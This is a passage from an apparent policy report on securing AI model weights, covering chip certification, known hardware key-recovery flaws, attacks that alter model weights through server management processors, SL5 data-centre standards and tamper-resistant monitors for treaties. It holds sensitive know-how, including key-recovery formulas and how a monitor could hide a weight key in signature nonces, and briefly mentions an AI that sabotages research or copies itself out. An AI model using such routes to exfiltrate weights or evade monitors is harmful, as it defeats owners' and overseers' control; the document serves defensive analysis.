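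The calculation fails if the attacker can influence which chips are sampled. A foundry that knows which chips will go to the laboratory can make sure those are clean, and the chance of detection is then zero for any sample size. Someone could also swap the samples on the way to the laboratory. The buyer should therefore draw the sample at random after delivery and guard it until the inspection. Chain-of-custody requirements would make swaps harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) includes them in a sketch of a very broad regulatory system, which is meant as an outline of the problem and not as a proposal.

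An attacker may also need to alter only a few chips. If one chip in a cluster of 100,000 has been altered, inspectors would have to destroy 95,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. A single altered accelerator might do limited damage, but an altered chip in the server that releases the keys to the weights could expose the whole model.

Buyers can make such targeting harder by picking the key server's chip themselves, at random. If they pick from 1,000 identical chips, an attacker who has altered one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. To get an even chance, the attacker would have to alter 500, and inspecting five of the other chips would reveal the attack about 97 per cent of the time, assuming the inspection never misses an alteration. This protects the buyer only if nobody can replace the chosen chip afterwards.

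## What security certificates require and how they have held up

Few buyers of accelerators can afford to destroy hundreds of them to inspect the chips under a microscope, and vendors rarely let customers read the designs. With certification, one laboratory instead examines the product in confidence, an authority checks the laboratory's work, and any buyer can use the result.

### From security target to certificate

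The vendor begins by writing a security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it should resist and the functions that resist them. An accredited laboratory then studies the design documents, tests the product and, at higher levels, tries to break it. Under the EU's certification scheme, EUCC, the laboratory records its findings, verdicts and reasons in an evaluation technical report (EUR-Lex, 2025). A certification body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), reviews the report and decides whether to issue a certificate.

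The vendor writes the security target, so it largely chooses which attackers the evaluation considers. If Intel or AMD excluded memory-bus attacks from a security target, as both do in their threat models, a product could be certified even though such attacks can extract its keys. Buyers can limit the vendor's choice by requiring a protection profile, a standard set of claims for one type of product, such as smartcard chips.

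A certificate covers one version of a product. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), a Norwegian page on an amendment to EUCC, reproduces the EU's distinction between minor and major changes. Minor changes, such as editorial corrections, go through a maintenance procedure without re-evaluation of the security functions. Changes that may weaken the assurance are major and require re-evaluation.

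The EU lists fixing an exploitable flaw as an example of a major change. A vendor that fixes one quickly may therefore sell a safer product that temporarily has no certificate. Accelerator vendors revise their firmware often, so their certified version may be out of date most of the time.

### Depth of evidence and strength of attacker

Common Criteria, the international standard on which EUCC is based, uses two scales that buyers often confuse. Evaluation Assurance Levels (EAL1 to EAL7) describe how much evidence the evaluators examine, while AVA_VAN levels (1 to 5) describe how strong an attacker the product has to resist. Each EAL requires a minimum AVA_VAN level.

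| Package | What it adds to the evidence | AVA_VAN | Attacker to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | Description of the interfaces and main parts | 2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Detailed design; source code or circuit description | 3 | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Design descriptions in a structured notation | 4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Formal model of the security policy | 5 | High |
| EAL7 | Formal specification and high-level design | 5 | High |

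Vendors can exceed the minimum requirements and mark this with a plus sign. Smartcard chips often combine EAL5 evidence with AVA_VAN 5, which vendors market as "EAL5+". Buyers cannot tell from the plus sign which requirement the vendor exceeded. A chip with EAL4 evidence and AVA_VAN 5 has to resist stronger attackers than a plain EAL5 chip, although its evaluators saw a less rigorous description of the design.

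Common Criteria requires formal models only at its top two levels, EAL6 and EAL7. At EAL6, the vendor must model the rules the product enforces, such as who may read which data. Even EAL7 does not require a machine-checked proof that reaches the RTL. Athalye and colleagues' Parfait devices have such a proof, so in this respect their evidence is stronger than Common Criteria requires at any level.

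EUCC uses the same methods but reports only two grades. "Substantial" corresponds to AVA_VAN 1 or 2 and "high" to AVA_VAN 3, 4 or 5. A product can therefore have a "high" certificate after resisting only an enhanced-basic attacker, so buyers need to look up the AVA_VAN number.

FIPS 140-3, the US and Canadian standard, applies to cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds keys and encrypts data. The laboratory checks the module against a fixed list of requirements instead of the vendor's own claims. It sends its report to a validation programme run by NIST, the US standards agency, and its Canadian counterpart. The four levels mainly describe access control and physical protection:

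- Level 1 requires ordinary production-quality components.
- Level 2 requires evidence of tampering, such as seals.
- Level 3 requires the module to erase its unprotected secrets if someone opens a cover.
- Level 4 requires tamper detection around the whole module and protection against induced faults.

| | Common Criteria and EUCC | FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory examines | The claims in the security target | A cryptographic module, against a fixed list |
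| Formal models | Required at EAL6 and EAL7 | A description of the module's states, but no machine-checked proof |
| Physical attacks | The laboratory attempts and scores them, if the target includes them | Set tests for each level |
| Side channels | Part of the attack testing for security chips | No compulsory leakage test when NIST adopted the standard |

### How evaluators score an attack

An evaluator who finds a way to break a product has to decide whether the attack is hard enough for the product to pass. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) is a draft of the EU's method for deciding this. The final version has applied since December 2025, according to the agency's page for the document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024). The evaluator scores the attack twice, once for developing it and once for repeating it on another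 device with instructions from whoever developed it, and adds the two scores.

The table gives the range of points for each factor and a made-up example.

| Factor | Developing | Repeating | Example: developing | Example: repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–6 | 0–10 | Over a month: 5 | Under a month: 6 |
| Expertise | 0–7 | 0–6 | One expert: 5 | One expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0–9 | 0–5 | Under a confidentiality agreement: 2 | Public: 0 |
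| Access to samples | 0–3 | 0–6 | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 30: 2 |
| Equipment | 0–7 | 0–8 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | | | 15 | 16 |

Evaluators can add up to 9 more points if developing the attack requires special samples, such as ones with known keys or defences switched off. An attack that would take too long to be useful counts as "not practical", and the product automatically gets the highest rating against it.

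A product resists basic attackers if its easiest known attack scores at least 16 points. The thresholds for enhanced-basic, moderate and high attackers are 21, 25 and 31. The example attack scores exactly 31, so a chip with this weakness could still pass at AVA_VAN 5, the highest rating. One expert with a few months and "specialised" equipment, which costs between €10,000 and €200,000, could therefore break a chip with that rating.

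ENISA expects a laboratory to spend about three person-months testing a new chip at AVA_VAN 5, while RAND's SL5 attacker has 1,000 people, who provide 12,000 person-months of work every year.

The scoring also favors secret designs. An attack that requires closely guarded design information can score 9 points for that factor, while the same attack on an open design such as OpenTitan scores none. Secrecy slows attackers, but it also keeps independent researchers from finding the flaw first.

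ENISA's separate method for devices with protective enclosures adds a factor for the attacker's window of opportunity. It would suit AI servers better than the smart card method, because an attacker has less access to a server in a guarded data centre than to a stolen card.

### Composite evaluation

A bank card may combine a chip from one company, an operating system from another and a payment application from a third. In a composite evaluation, the laboratory accepts the chip's existing certificate and examines what the later companies added. It receives a special report from the chip's evaluation, which describes how the chip behaved under attack and what software must do to use the chip safely.

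ENISA estimates that AVA_VAN 5 testing of new software on a certified chip takes one to three person-months. The laboratory may use test samples to study how the software interacts with the chip, but not to repeat the chip's evaluation. It must still check that the software follows the chipmaker's guidance and consider any chip function that the chip's evaluation left out.

An accelerator maker could use this method to build on a certified root of trust. This would avoid repeating work, but any flaw the first laboratory missed would end up in every product that used the component. The three best-known failures of certified security hardware show how widely such a flaw can spread.

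### ROCA, TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK

| | ROCA (2017) | TPM-Fail (2019) | EUCLEAK (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Common Criteria EAL5+; FIPS 140-2 | STMicroelectronics: Common Criteria EAL4+ and FIPS 140-2; Intel: FIPS 140-2 | Common Criteria with AVA_VAN 4 or 5 |
| Flaw | RSA primes were too predictable | Signing time depended on a secret number | Time of one step in signing depended on a secret number |
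| What the attacker needed | The public key | Timing measurements, possibly over a network | Minutes with a probe beside the chip |
| Time unnoticed | At least five years | Not established | About 14 years |

**ROCA** was a flaw in a software library for Infineon's security chips. An RSA key depends on two large random primes. To generate them quickly, the library used only primes of the form:

p = k · M + (65537^a mod M)

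M is a fixed product of small primes, and only k and a are random. Each prime in a 2,048-bit key should contain about 1,000 bits of randomness, but these primes contained only about 300. Nemec and colleagues estimated that an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one for $20,000 to $40,000 of computing time, or less than $100 for a 1,024-bit key. Estonia had to replace the keys on roughly 750,000 identity cards.

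Infineon said that BSI had certified the function as part of the library, and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. The numbers it generated were prime and the keys worked, so functional tests would have passed. The formula was also secret, and outside researchers worked it out only after they noticed patterns in large numbers of keys.

TPM-Fail examined trusted platform modules (TPMs), which hold keys and help check the software that starts a computer. Moghimi and colleagues found that signing time depended on a secret number in both a chip from STMicroelectronics and Intel's firmware TPM. They recovered a signing key from Intel's TPM in less than two minutes, using about 1,300 timing measurements. Recovering one from the STMicroelectronics chip took almost 40,000 measurements. They also recovered a key from a server over a network.

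The FIPS certificates did not cover resistance to this kind of attack. The Common Criteria certificate is harder to defend, because its protection profile listed side channels among the threats. The attackers needed only a clock, so the laboratory could have found the leak without special equipment. There appears to be no public explanation of why it missed the leak.

**EUCLEAK** was another timing leak in Infineon's library. For each ECDSA signature, a chip picks a fresh secret number k, called a nonce. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, gives the formula for the second half of the signature, s:

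s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

Here h is the hash of the message, r is the first half of the signature, d is the private key and N is a public constant. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the formula to calculate d, because everything else is public:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

The chip calculated k⁻¹ by repeated division, and the number and duration of the steps depended on the value it was inverting. For example, inverting 5 modulo 17 takes three divisions, while inverting 16 takes two. Infineon had disguised k by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was small enough for Roche to find by trial and error.

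Roche first studied a smartcard that let him choose the keys, then attacked a YubiKey 5Ci, a device for logging in to websites. The attack took two years to develop. Carrying it out required a few minutes with the opened device and about a day of computing, though he thought more engineering could cut the computing to less than an hour. The equipment cost about €10,000, plus €30,000 for an oscilloscope that he believed was better than necessary.

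Between 2010 and 2024, the affected chips and library went through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN 4 or 5 and almost 30 maintenance procedures. If each evaluation had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it was 0.95^80, or less than 2 per cent. Either each evaluation's chance of finding it was much lower than 5 per cent, or the evaluations were not fully independent. Both are plausible, because Roche believes nobody had previously published a side-channel attack on this form of the inversion, and evaluators reuse earlier results.

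The YubiKey's chip was certified at EAL6+, a level that requires a formal model of the security policy. That model did not prevent the leak, probably because it did not include timing.

Infineon confirmed a tested fix in July 2024, about three months after Roche reported the flaw. Some BSI-certified products apparently had to be recertified with new software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Attacks also become easier to repeat once they are published. Kondziela's *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025) describes how the security company NCC Group took on a request to duplicate EUCLEAK within months of its publication.

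### Did the certificates promise too much?

Defenders of certification can reply that a certificate covers only the stated threats and is meant only to make attacks difficult. EUCLEAK partly supports this reply, since the attack took an expert two years to develop and requires physical access to each device. Roche advises people to keep using affected YubiKeys rather than log in without one, because the keys still protect against fake websites.

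But EUCLEAK was within the scope of the certificates, and a product certified at the highest level, AVA_VAN 5, should probably have resisted it. Under ENISA's current tables, developing the attack might score 14 points: 6 for time, 5 for an expert and 3 for specialised equipment. Development took two years, but the tables give that no more points than five months. Repeating the attack might score 9: 3 for taking less than a day, 2 for a competent attacker following instructions and 4 for equipment. The total is 23, and AVA_VAN 5 requires products to resist any attack that scores below 31.

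This is a rough estimate, not an official score. It would rise to about 30 if the attack were assumed to require more expertise, more time to repeat and a practice card that is harder to get. ENISA's method lets the vendor challenge the laboratory's scores, and the certification body settles any disagreement they cannot resolve.

The reply also fails for ROCA, because an attacker needed no access to the device. In all three cases, the certificate was reasonable evidence that competent people had spent a few months looking for known weaknesses, but poor evidence that no cheap attack existed.

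### Certified AI hardware in 2026

NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a FIPS 140-3 Level 2 certificate, number 5446, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, which helped NVIDIA obtain it. The certificate was probably issued in late July or early August 2026, when certificates with nearby numbers were issued, according to the laboratory atsec's list, *Cryptographic Testing*. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* shows that the H100 was already under test in February 2024, so validation took almost two and a half years. NVIDIA released a new generation of GPUs in the meantime.

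Level 2 means tampering should leave visible evidence. It does not require the GPU to erase keys when someone opens it, and it does not show that the GPU keeps model weights secret. The certificate covers the GPU but not the confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which also handles the weights. Each FIPS certificate has a public security policy that defines the exact boundary, firmware versions and modes. A buyer should compare these with the settings in use.

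Other parts of AI servers are at different stages:

- Amazon's Nitro Card Security Engine reached "finalization" in June 2026 after more than a year in the validation queue, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for that product.
- A security module for NVIDIA's Vera processor entered review in September 2026, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for it still gave that status in early November.
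- AMD's Versal, a programmable chip, was still with a testing laboratory in late November, according to NIST's *IUT List*.

No Common Criteria certificate appears to cover the confidential-computing functions of a data-centre accelerator. The most common certified component in AI servers is probably the TPM, and Roche found the EUCLEAK weakness in Infineon's TPMs too. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop highly vetted, open-source designs for secure boot, confidential computing and on-chip tamper-proofing for AI chips. Standards for whole data centres have a similar gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most widely used ones were not written for AI training.

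### Attack scores and AI

ENISA's scores assume that skilled human work is scarce. The scoring document already covers attacks that use machine learning to interpret side-channel measurements, and it counts a high-end GPU as standard equipment. It also says that its tables need regular revision, but the reasons it lists concern computing power and tools. It does not consider the possibility that an AI model could replace the expert.

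The evidence on how much current models have lowered the scores is indirect. The AI-written proofs about Signal's compiled code suggest that agents can do some of the slow, low-level work needed to find a firmware flaw, but that project did not attack a chip.

If an AI model let a competent technician do the expert's work in the made-up attack that scored 31, the score would fall to 26, which is only enough for the moderate rating. If it also cut the development and the repetition to less than a week each, the score would fall to 21, the minimum for enhanced-basic, and the chip would drop from AVA_VAN 5 to AVA_VAN 3 without any change to its circuits.

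AI would probably help less with attacks that depend on physical work, because someone still has to obtain samples, open the package and place the probe. ROCA and TPM-Fail required none of this, so a capable model could make the most difference with flaws like these.

Laboratories can use the same models, and might then find in three months what once took two years. That would improve new certificates but not those already issued. EUR-Lex explains that, under EU rules, a change in the threat environment could require the re-assessment of a certified product even if the product has not changed. The certification body can then confirm, extend or withdraw the certificate. Buyers who depend on older certificates could ask for a re-assessment in which the laboratory attacks the product with current models.

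## Combining certified parts into a secure data centre

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker who controls one of a server's support processors can change an AI model while it runs. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the team remotely altered a model's weights on an NVIDIA platform, and the model then gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the researchers said the user would not notice it.

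The attack began outside the accelerator. The attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches either the server's data processing unit (DPU) or its baseboard management controller (BMC). The DPU is a chip that handles the server's network and storage traffic and can read and write the machine's memory. The BMC is a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators restart the server, open its console and replace its firmware remotely. Certain security settings, which CNN does not name, also have to be off.

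An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company had found nothing in these "hypothetical scenarios" that the industry did not already know, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN, saw no reason to doubt them and considered the attack fundamentally the same as others that use direct memory access.

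These statements are compatible. Like the seL4 proof, the protection holds only if every server is configured to limit each device's access to memory, and a certificate for the GPU does not show that this is the case.

### What lies between the parts

Certificates and proofs usually establish that a part is secure if its surroundings behave in a certain way. To combine two parts securely, an engineer has to show that each provides what the other assumes. The Fabricked attack exploited a gap of this kind between AMD's security processor and the boot firmware. Such gaps can let a server leak data even when every part has passed its evaluation.

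Management controllers are a weak point because they sit beneath the operating system, where most security software cannot monitor them. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Lava found 36,872 controllers reachable from the public internet. About two-thirds disclosed a value calculated from the password before login. An attacker can use that value to test password guesses on their own computers, so the server records no failed logins.

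Supermicro made most of the servers that responded. To comply with a California law, it has replaced its shared factory password with a unique password of ten capital letters for each server. That allows 26^10, or about 141 trillion, possibilities, and Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in about an hour. An auditor who checked only that every server had a unique password would have passed these machines.

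Operators are supposed to keep management controllers on a separate network, but that separation can fail by accident. On many servers, the controller and the host share one network port. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* explains that after a configuration reset, the controller may join whichever network the cable leads to. The article also covers research by HD Moore, who in 2026 confirmed 123 vulnerabilities in products from eight vendors. These flaws could let an attacker already inside an organisation's network easily take over about a third of its controllers, up from 12 per cent before. According to CNN, the flaws also offer a way into the systems that Eclypsium studied.

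Monitoring software creates another connection between parts. Lava found more than 2,000 servers on which an NVIDIA tool exposed GPU data to the internet without requiring a password, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). The exposed data covered over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million. On hundreds of these servers, an outsider could have crashed the tool and left the operator unable to see what the GPUs were doing.

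Parts that look separate on a diagram may also share an administrator or a signing key. If one administrator can change the key server's rules, the firewall and the management controllers, an attacker who takes over that person's account gets past all three. An attacker who obtains a key that signs the firmware of several devices can likewise get past all of them. No product certificate covers this, because the customer decides who holds which account and key.

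### RAND's sealed inference centre

One response is to design the whole building around a single task. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility that only runs trained models. The design combines rigorous partitioning, data diodes, formally verified protocols between the partitions, and components with as few features as possible.

Partitioning means dividing the system so that an attacker who takes over one part gains as little as possible. In a simple layout, one group of machines might receive prompts, another hold the weights and run the model, and a third send out the answers. An intruder who got into the machines that receive prompts would still have to break into the second group to reach the weights.

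A data diode physically allows data to flow in only one direction. In a common optical design, the sending side has a light source but no detector, and the receiving side has a detector but no light source, so no software fault can reverse the flow. With a diode between the prompt machines and the model, an intruder could send data towards the weights but could not get any back through the diode.

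Diodes make ordinary communication harder because the sender gets no acknowledgement, so it has to repeat messages or add extra data that lets the receiver repair gaps. A diode also controls the direction of data but not its content. The facility has to send answers out, and malicious software on the model's side could hide pieces of the weights in them.

Verified protocols limit what the partitions can send each other. Engineers specify every permitted message, such as a prompt of limited length with an identification number. They then try to prove that no sequence of messages, however malformed, can make the receiving partition load new code or release a key. The proof must cover sequences because an attacker may combine permitted messages in an unexpected way, as in the SPDM flaw. As with the password check, the proof must also allow answers to depend to some extent on the secret weights,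 because every useful answer does.

RAND accepts fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access as trade-offs of this design. Fixed software keeps earlier proofs and tests valid but delays repairs when someone finds a flaw. Limited connectivity would rule out many uses in which a model searches the web or operates other programs. Restricted access makes broken accelerators harder to replace.

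RAND therefore recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says operators can build them today with proven technologies. In 2024 it had described SL5 as "currently not possible". The new claim is narrower because it covers only a facility that does one job with unchanging software. RAND also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping now. The combination of these technologies is still unproven, and flaws in the connections between them may appear only when someone builds and attacks a prototype.

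### The SL5 Standard

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* covers a wider range of work, including training and research. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its 43 controls mostly as additions to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. One control comes from NIST's separate guidance on supply chains.

Many entries in the catalogue contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one requires diverse technologies for components the organisation chooses. The SL5 draft fills in this blank with the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings, and requires at least two in a row from different manufacturers. The draft's 43 controls cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. A complete standard would add most of the controls from existing high-security baselines.

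In the draft, the network that handles protected models has no connection to outside networks. It contains "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that hold the weights and run only tested and signed code. Racks in these enclaves must reduce radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power.

The accelerators need their own root of trust and must support attestation, encrypt the links between chips, and resist tampering. They must run only signed code, including the small routines that do the arithmetic. They must also control access to their own memory, so that even a privileged host cannot override the access rules. These features would support the design in which only the accelerator can decrypt the data.

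Such an accelerator would block much of what Eclypsium demonstrated. A hijacked DPU could still interrupt the work, but it could read only encrypted weights from the server's main memory, and it could not change them undetected if the encryption includes integrity checks. Commercial accelerators still fall short of this, but Thiergart and colleagues cite a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that keeps the CPU out of the trusted computing base. They warn that buyers must negotiate such features while a chip is still being designed. None of the 43 controls specifically covers management controllers, although the baselines to be added later may.

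The draft's most distinctive measure is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. Unlike a filter, it works even if nobody recognises the theft. The draft leaves the rate open, but simple arithmetic shows the trade-off. At 100,000 bits per second, a terabyte of weights would take:

8 × 10^12 / 100,000 = 80 million seconds, or about 2.5 years

The same link could carry about 3,000 tokens of text per second, assuming four bytes per token. That might serve a few dozen people or programs at once, but not millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answers.

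Like a slow side channel, the link could still leak small secrets. It would carry a short description of a valuable research idea in under a second. The draft includes research secrets among the assets to protect, so it needs other safeguards for them.

Thiergart and colleagues are open about several other gaps:

- Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough to keep out a state's agents.
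- Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data or prompts that a capable attacker has poisoned.
- Two encryption devices in a row may not protect a long-distance link against a state.
- Suitable accelerators may not be available in time.
- The draft contains no measures specific to an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out, although the authors treat this as a form of insider threat.

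The task force is still testing whether the design is practical. Its members are building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to a staff profile from MATS, a research training programme.

### Training is harder to seal than inference

| | Inference in a sealed centre | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Data coming in | Prompts | Large datasets and new code |
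| Data going out | Answers | Experimental results; exchanges with other sites |
| Software changes | Rare | Frequent |
| Locations | Can be one | Increasingly several |

RAND's restrictions would stop most training work. Researchers change their code constantly, and every change can invalidate earlier evidence. The SL5 draft bans interactive programming inside weight enclaves and moves experiments to a less restricted part of the isolated network. Experiments that need the weights must still wait for testing and signing. That would heavily burden the draft's main intended user, a company whose models write and run their own research experiments.

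Training across several sites conflicts with the limit on outgoing data. Microsoft links data centres with dedicated optical fibre so that they can train one model together. Under the SL5 draft, each weight enclave must stay within one facility, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives. The rate limit that delays a thief by 2.5 years would delay the company's own copy just as long. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this rule may make training across several sites infeasible. As a speculative alternative, they suggest that sites could exchange drives once a day.

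The Foundation for American Innovation instead limited its review of existing standards to training centres with a single owner and user, and warned that adding inference makes the problem much more complex. The two views differ because inference can mean very different things. Serving millions of customers on shared hardware requires many outside connections, whereas RAND's sealed centre would have few.

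According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research unless they change course. If they don't reach it by then, the first models that most need this protection would be trained without it, and a sealed inference centre could protect only the finished copies it received.

### An assurance case for the weights

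An assurance case is a way to check whether measures like these fit together. It is a tree with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it that together support it, and evidence at the ends of the branches. The author also states the assumptions each branch depends on. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long required similar documents, called safety cases.

The table sketches a case for the claim "the weights do not leave this site", which here means that nobody can remove a copy they can read.

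| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The network is too slow to carry out the weights | Tests of the rate limiter; a survey of all cables | Nobody has added a connection since the survey |
| A stolen drive or server is useless | Encryption tests; attacks on the enclosures | The thief does not have the key |
| The keys stay inside their hardware | Proofs; side-channel tests; chip inspection | The inspected chips represent those in use |
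| Radiation and power lines reveal too little | Measurements outside the shielding | Doors and filters remain as tested |
| Management processors open no other route | Configuration checks; attempted break-ins | Settings stay the same after repairs |
| Staff cannot override these measures alone | Records of two-person approval | The two people do not work together |

Evaluators can start at the top of the tree and ask whether the main claim could be false even if all the supporting claims were true. For instance, if a camera faced a screen that displayed weights, the tree would need another branch. Evaluators can also start at the bottom and ask who is responsible for keeping each assumption true. Eclypsium's demonstration would count against the fifth claim even if all the evidence about the accelerator were sound.

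The case can also show what the evidence does not cover. This tree concerns theft, so it gives no assurance that the model's answers are unaltered. The main claim would still be true if an attacker changed the weights, as Eclypsium did, so a claim about integrity needs its own tree.

An author can still forget a branch, and a long document may make a weak argument look thorough. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) suggest deriving constraints from the losses the operator must prevent, instead of starting with known threats and lists of controls. This could reduce the chance of missing an attack route that isn't on any standard list, but it still depends on the analysts' imagination.

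### Why layers fail together

Several assumptions in the tree could fail for the same reason. Suppose a site has three layers of protection, and a given attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting through each. If the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

Now suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance that a single event defeats all three, such as the theft of an administrator's account that controls them. The total becomes:

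0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.021, or about 2.1 per cent

A shared weakness that looks small makes the site about 21 times as likely to fail. Adding more layers hardly helps if they share it too.

| Layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | With a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 2.0% |

RAND's 2024 benchmarks call for eight layers at SL5, so the last row applies to a site with eight layers that doesn't separate its administrators. With three layers, halving the probability of the common cause would reduce the risk to about 1.1 per cent, a far greater improvement than adding five more layers.

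The percentages are invented, and nobody has good data for real ones. A capable attacker will look for whatever the layers have in common rather than choose routes at random. The common cause may therefore deserve more weight than an engineer would give it when estimating accidental failures.

The SL5 draft's rule about two manufacturers addresses one kind of common cause of failure. It would not help if both devices contained the same security chip or software library, as many of the products affected by ROCA and EUCLEAK did. Diversity also adds complexity, which NIST's catalogue warns can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations. Evaluators would need to trace suppliers, keys and administrator accounts across the layers before treating the layers as independent.

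### NIST's draft and who checks

In July 2026, NIST published its first draft guidance on the subject, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones: computing, data storage, outside access and management. They compare it with a scientific supercomputer, for which NIST already has guidance, and identify the differences that create new threats.

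The management zone matters most when combining parts, because its administrators and software can reach the other zones. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant. An attacker who takes over a management controller may be able to change the software that starts the server, and that change can survive a new operating system and new drives. Guo and Tomlinson also discuss chips that give wrong results because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. These defects could corrupt a model without any attacker, so a site that wants to show its computations are correct has to look for accidental errors as well as sabotage.

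The draft is more optimistic about confidential computing than the evidence supports. Guo and Tomlinson write that it isolates data even from the data centre's operators, but the memory-bus attacks contradict this for operators with physical access to the servers.

SP 800-239 gives an inspector little to check so far. It analyses threats and offers basic recommendations, but leaves the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to separate work. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that no established standards, guidelines or best practices exist specifically for AI data centre security. Private organisations may use the document voluntarily, and NIST does not require anyone to use the additions to SP 800-53 that it is preparing for AI systems.

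The SL5 draft sets firmer requirements but has the company check its own compliance. It takes its rules for secure rooms from US intelligence agencies but makes the company's own chief security officer or site security manager the accrediting authority. That person may know the site better than any outsider, but their employer loses money when a failed check delays a training run. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-accreditation gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

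Government accreditors could also draw on secret knowledge of how states attack such sites, which matters for a standard meant to protect against those states. But foreign customers and governments might not trust their verdict, and the accrediting government would need enough specialists. An independent laboratory could do part of the work, as laboratories already do for chips, if it had a standard to test against. It would also need access to the building, the configurations and some of the company's most sensitive designs.

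Whoever checks the data centre has to keep checking it. Guo and Tomlinson argue that audits based on occasional snapshots do not suit systems that change so often, and call for automatic records in real time. For the assurance case above, that would mean rechecking the affected branches whenever someone replaces a server, updates firmware or changes an administrator's rights. The inspector would also need evidence that the recording system was working.

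Some proposals would give governments information without requiring them to certify anything. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US government map the supply chains of AI data centres and require the centres to report cyber incidents, either through its incident-reporting rules or through its purchasing contracts. Evaluators could use these reports to learn which assumptions fail in practice and to replace invented percentages with measured ones, though the reports would be less useful against thefts that nobody detects.

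## Monitoring hardware that distrusting parties can both accept

A state that accredits its own data centres will not easily convince a rival. Suppose two states agree to limit the size of AI training runs, and each installs monitors in the other's data centres. The host state needs to know that a monitor reveals only the agreed answer, such as "this run stayed below the limit", and the inspecting state needs to know that the answer is true. These needs conflict because anyone who can open the monitor to check it can also alter it.

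Arms-control specialists distinguish certification, in which the host satisfies itself that the equipment is safe and cannot leak secrets, from authentication, in which the inspector satisfies itself that the equipment is genuine and reports accurately. A product certificate such as FIPS 140-3 may help with either, but only if the party relying on it trusts the laboratory that tested the product.

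### Information barriers

An inspector can confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. An information barrier is the hardware and software between the detector and the inspector. It analyses the measurement inside a closed device and shows only the result, for example as a green or red light.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites two such systems. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. TRIS used custom electronics to perform a single operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. Britain and Norway also designed an information barrier together, so that neither had to accept the other's design.

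Joint design does not show that a particular unit matches the drawings, so specialists add random selection. Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical units. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dismantle. A host that had altered one unit would have a one in ten chance of seeing it used and a nine in ten chance of getting caught. The host keeps the unit used for the measurement because it may still hold secret data. Since the inspector can never dismantle that unit, both sides have to watch it from the moment it is selected.

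Inspectors learn more from the dismantling when the electronics are simple. In 2019 Kütt and Glaser at Princeton built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor with a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100 GPU. An inspector can examine every transistor in the 6502, and its designers could not have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later.

AI monitors also report far more often than a warhead detector, and every report could leak information. In the late 1970s Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories found that an authentication scheme proposed for monitoring missile silos could carry hidden bits in its messages. Modern signatures can have the same weakness. Anyone who knows an ECDSA signing key can calculate each signature's nonce, the random number that EUCLEAK exposed. A dishonest monitor could use an encrypted 256-bit weight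 key as the nonce, and the host would see only a valid signature. The host can prevent this by requiring a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message.

### Claims signed by the accelerator

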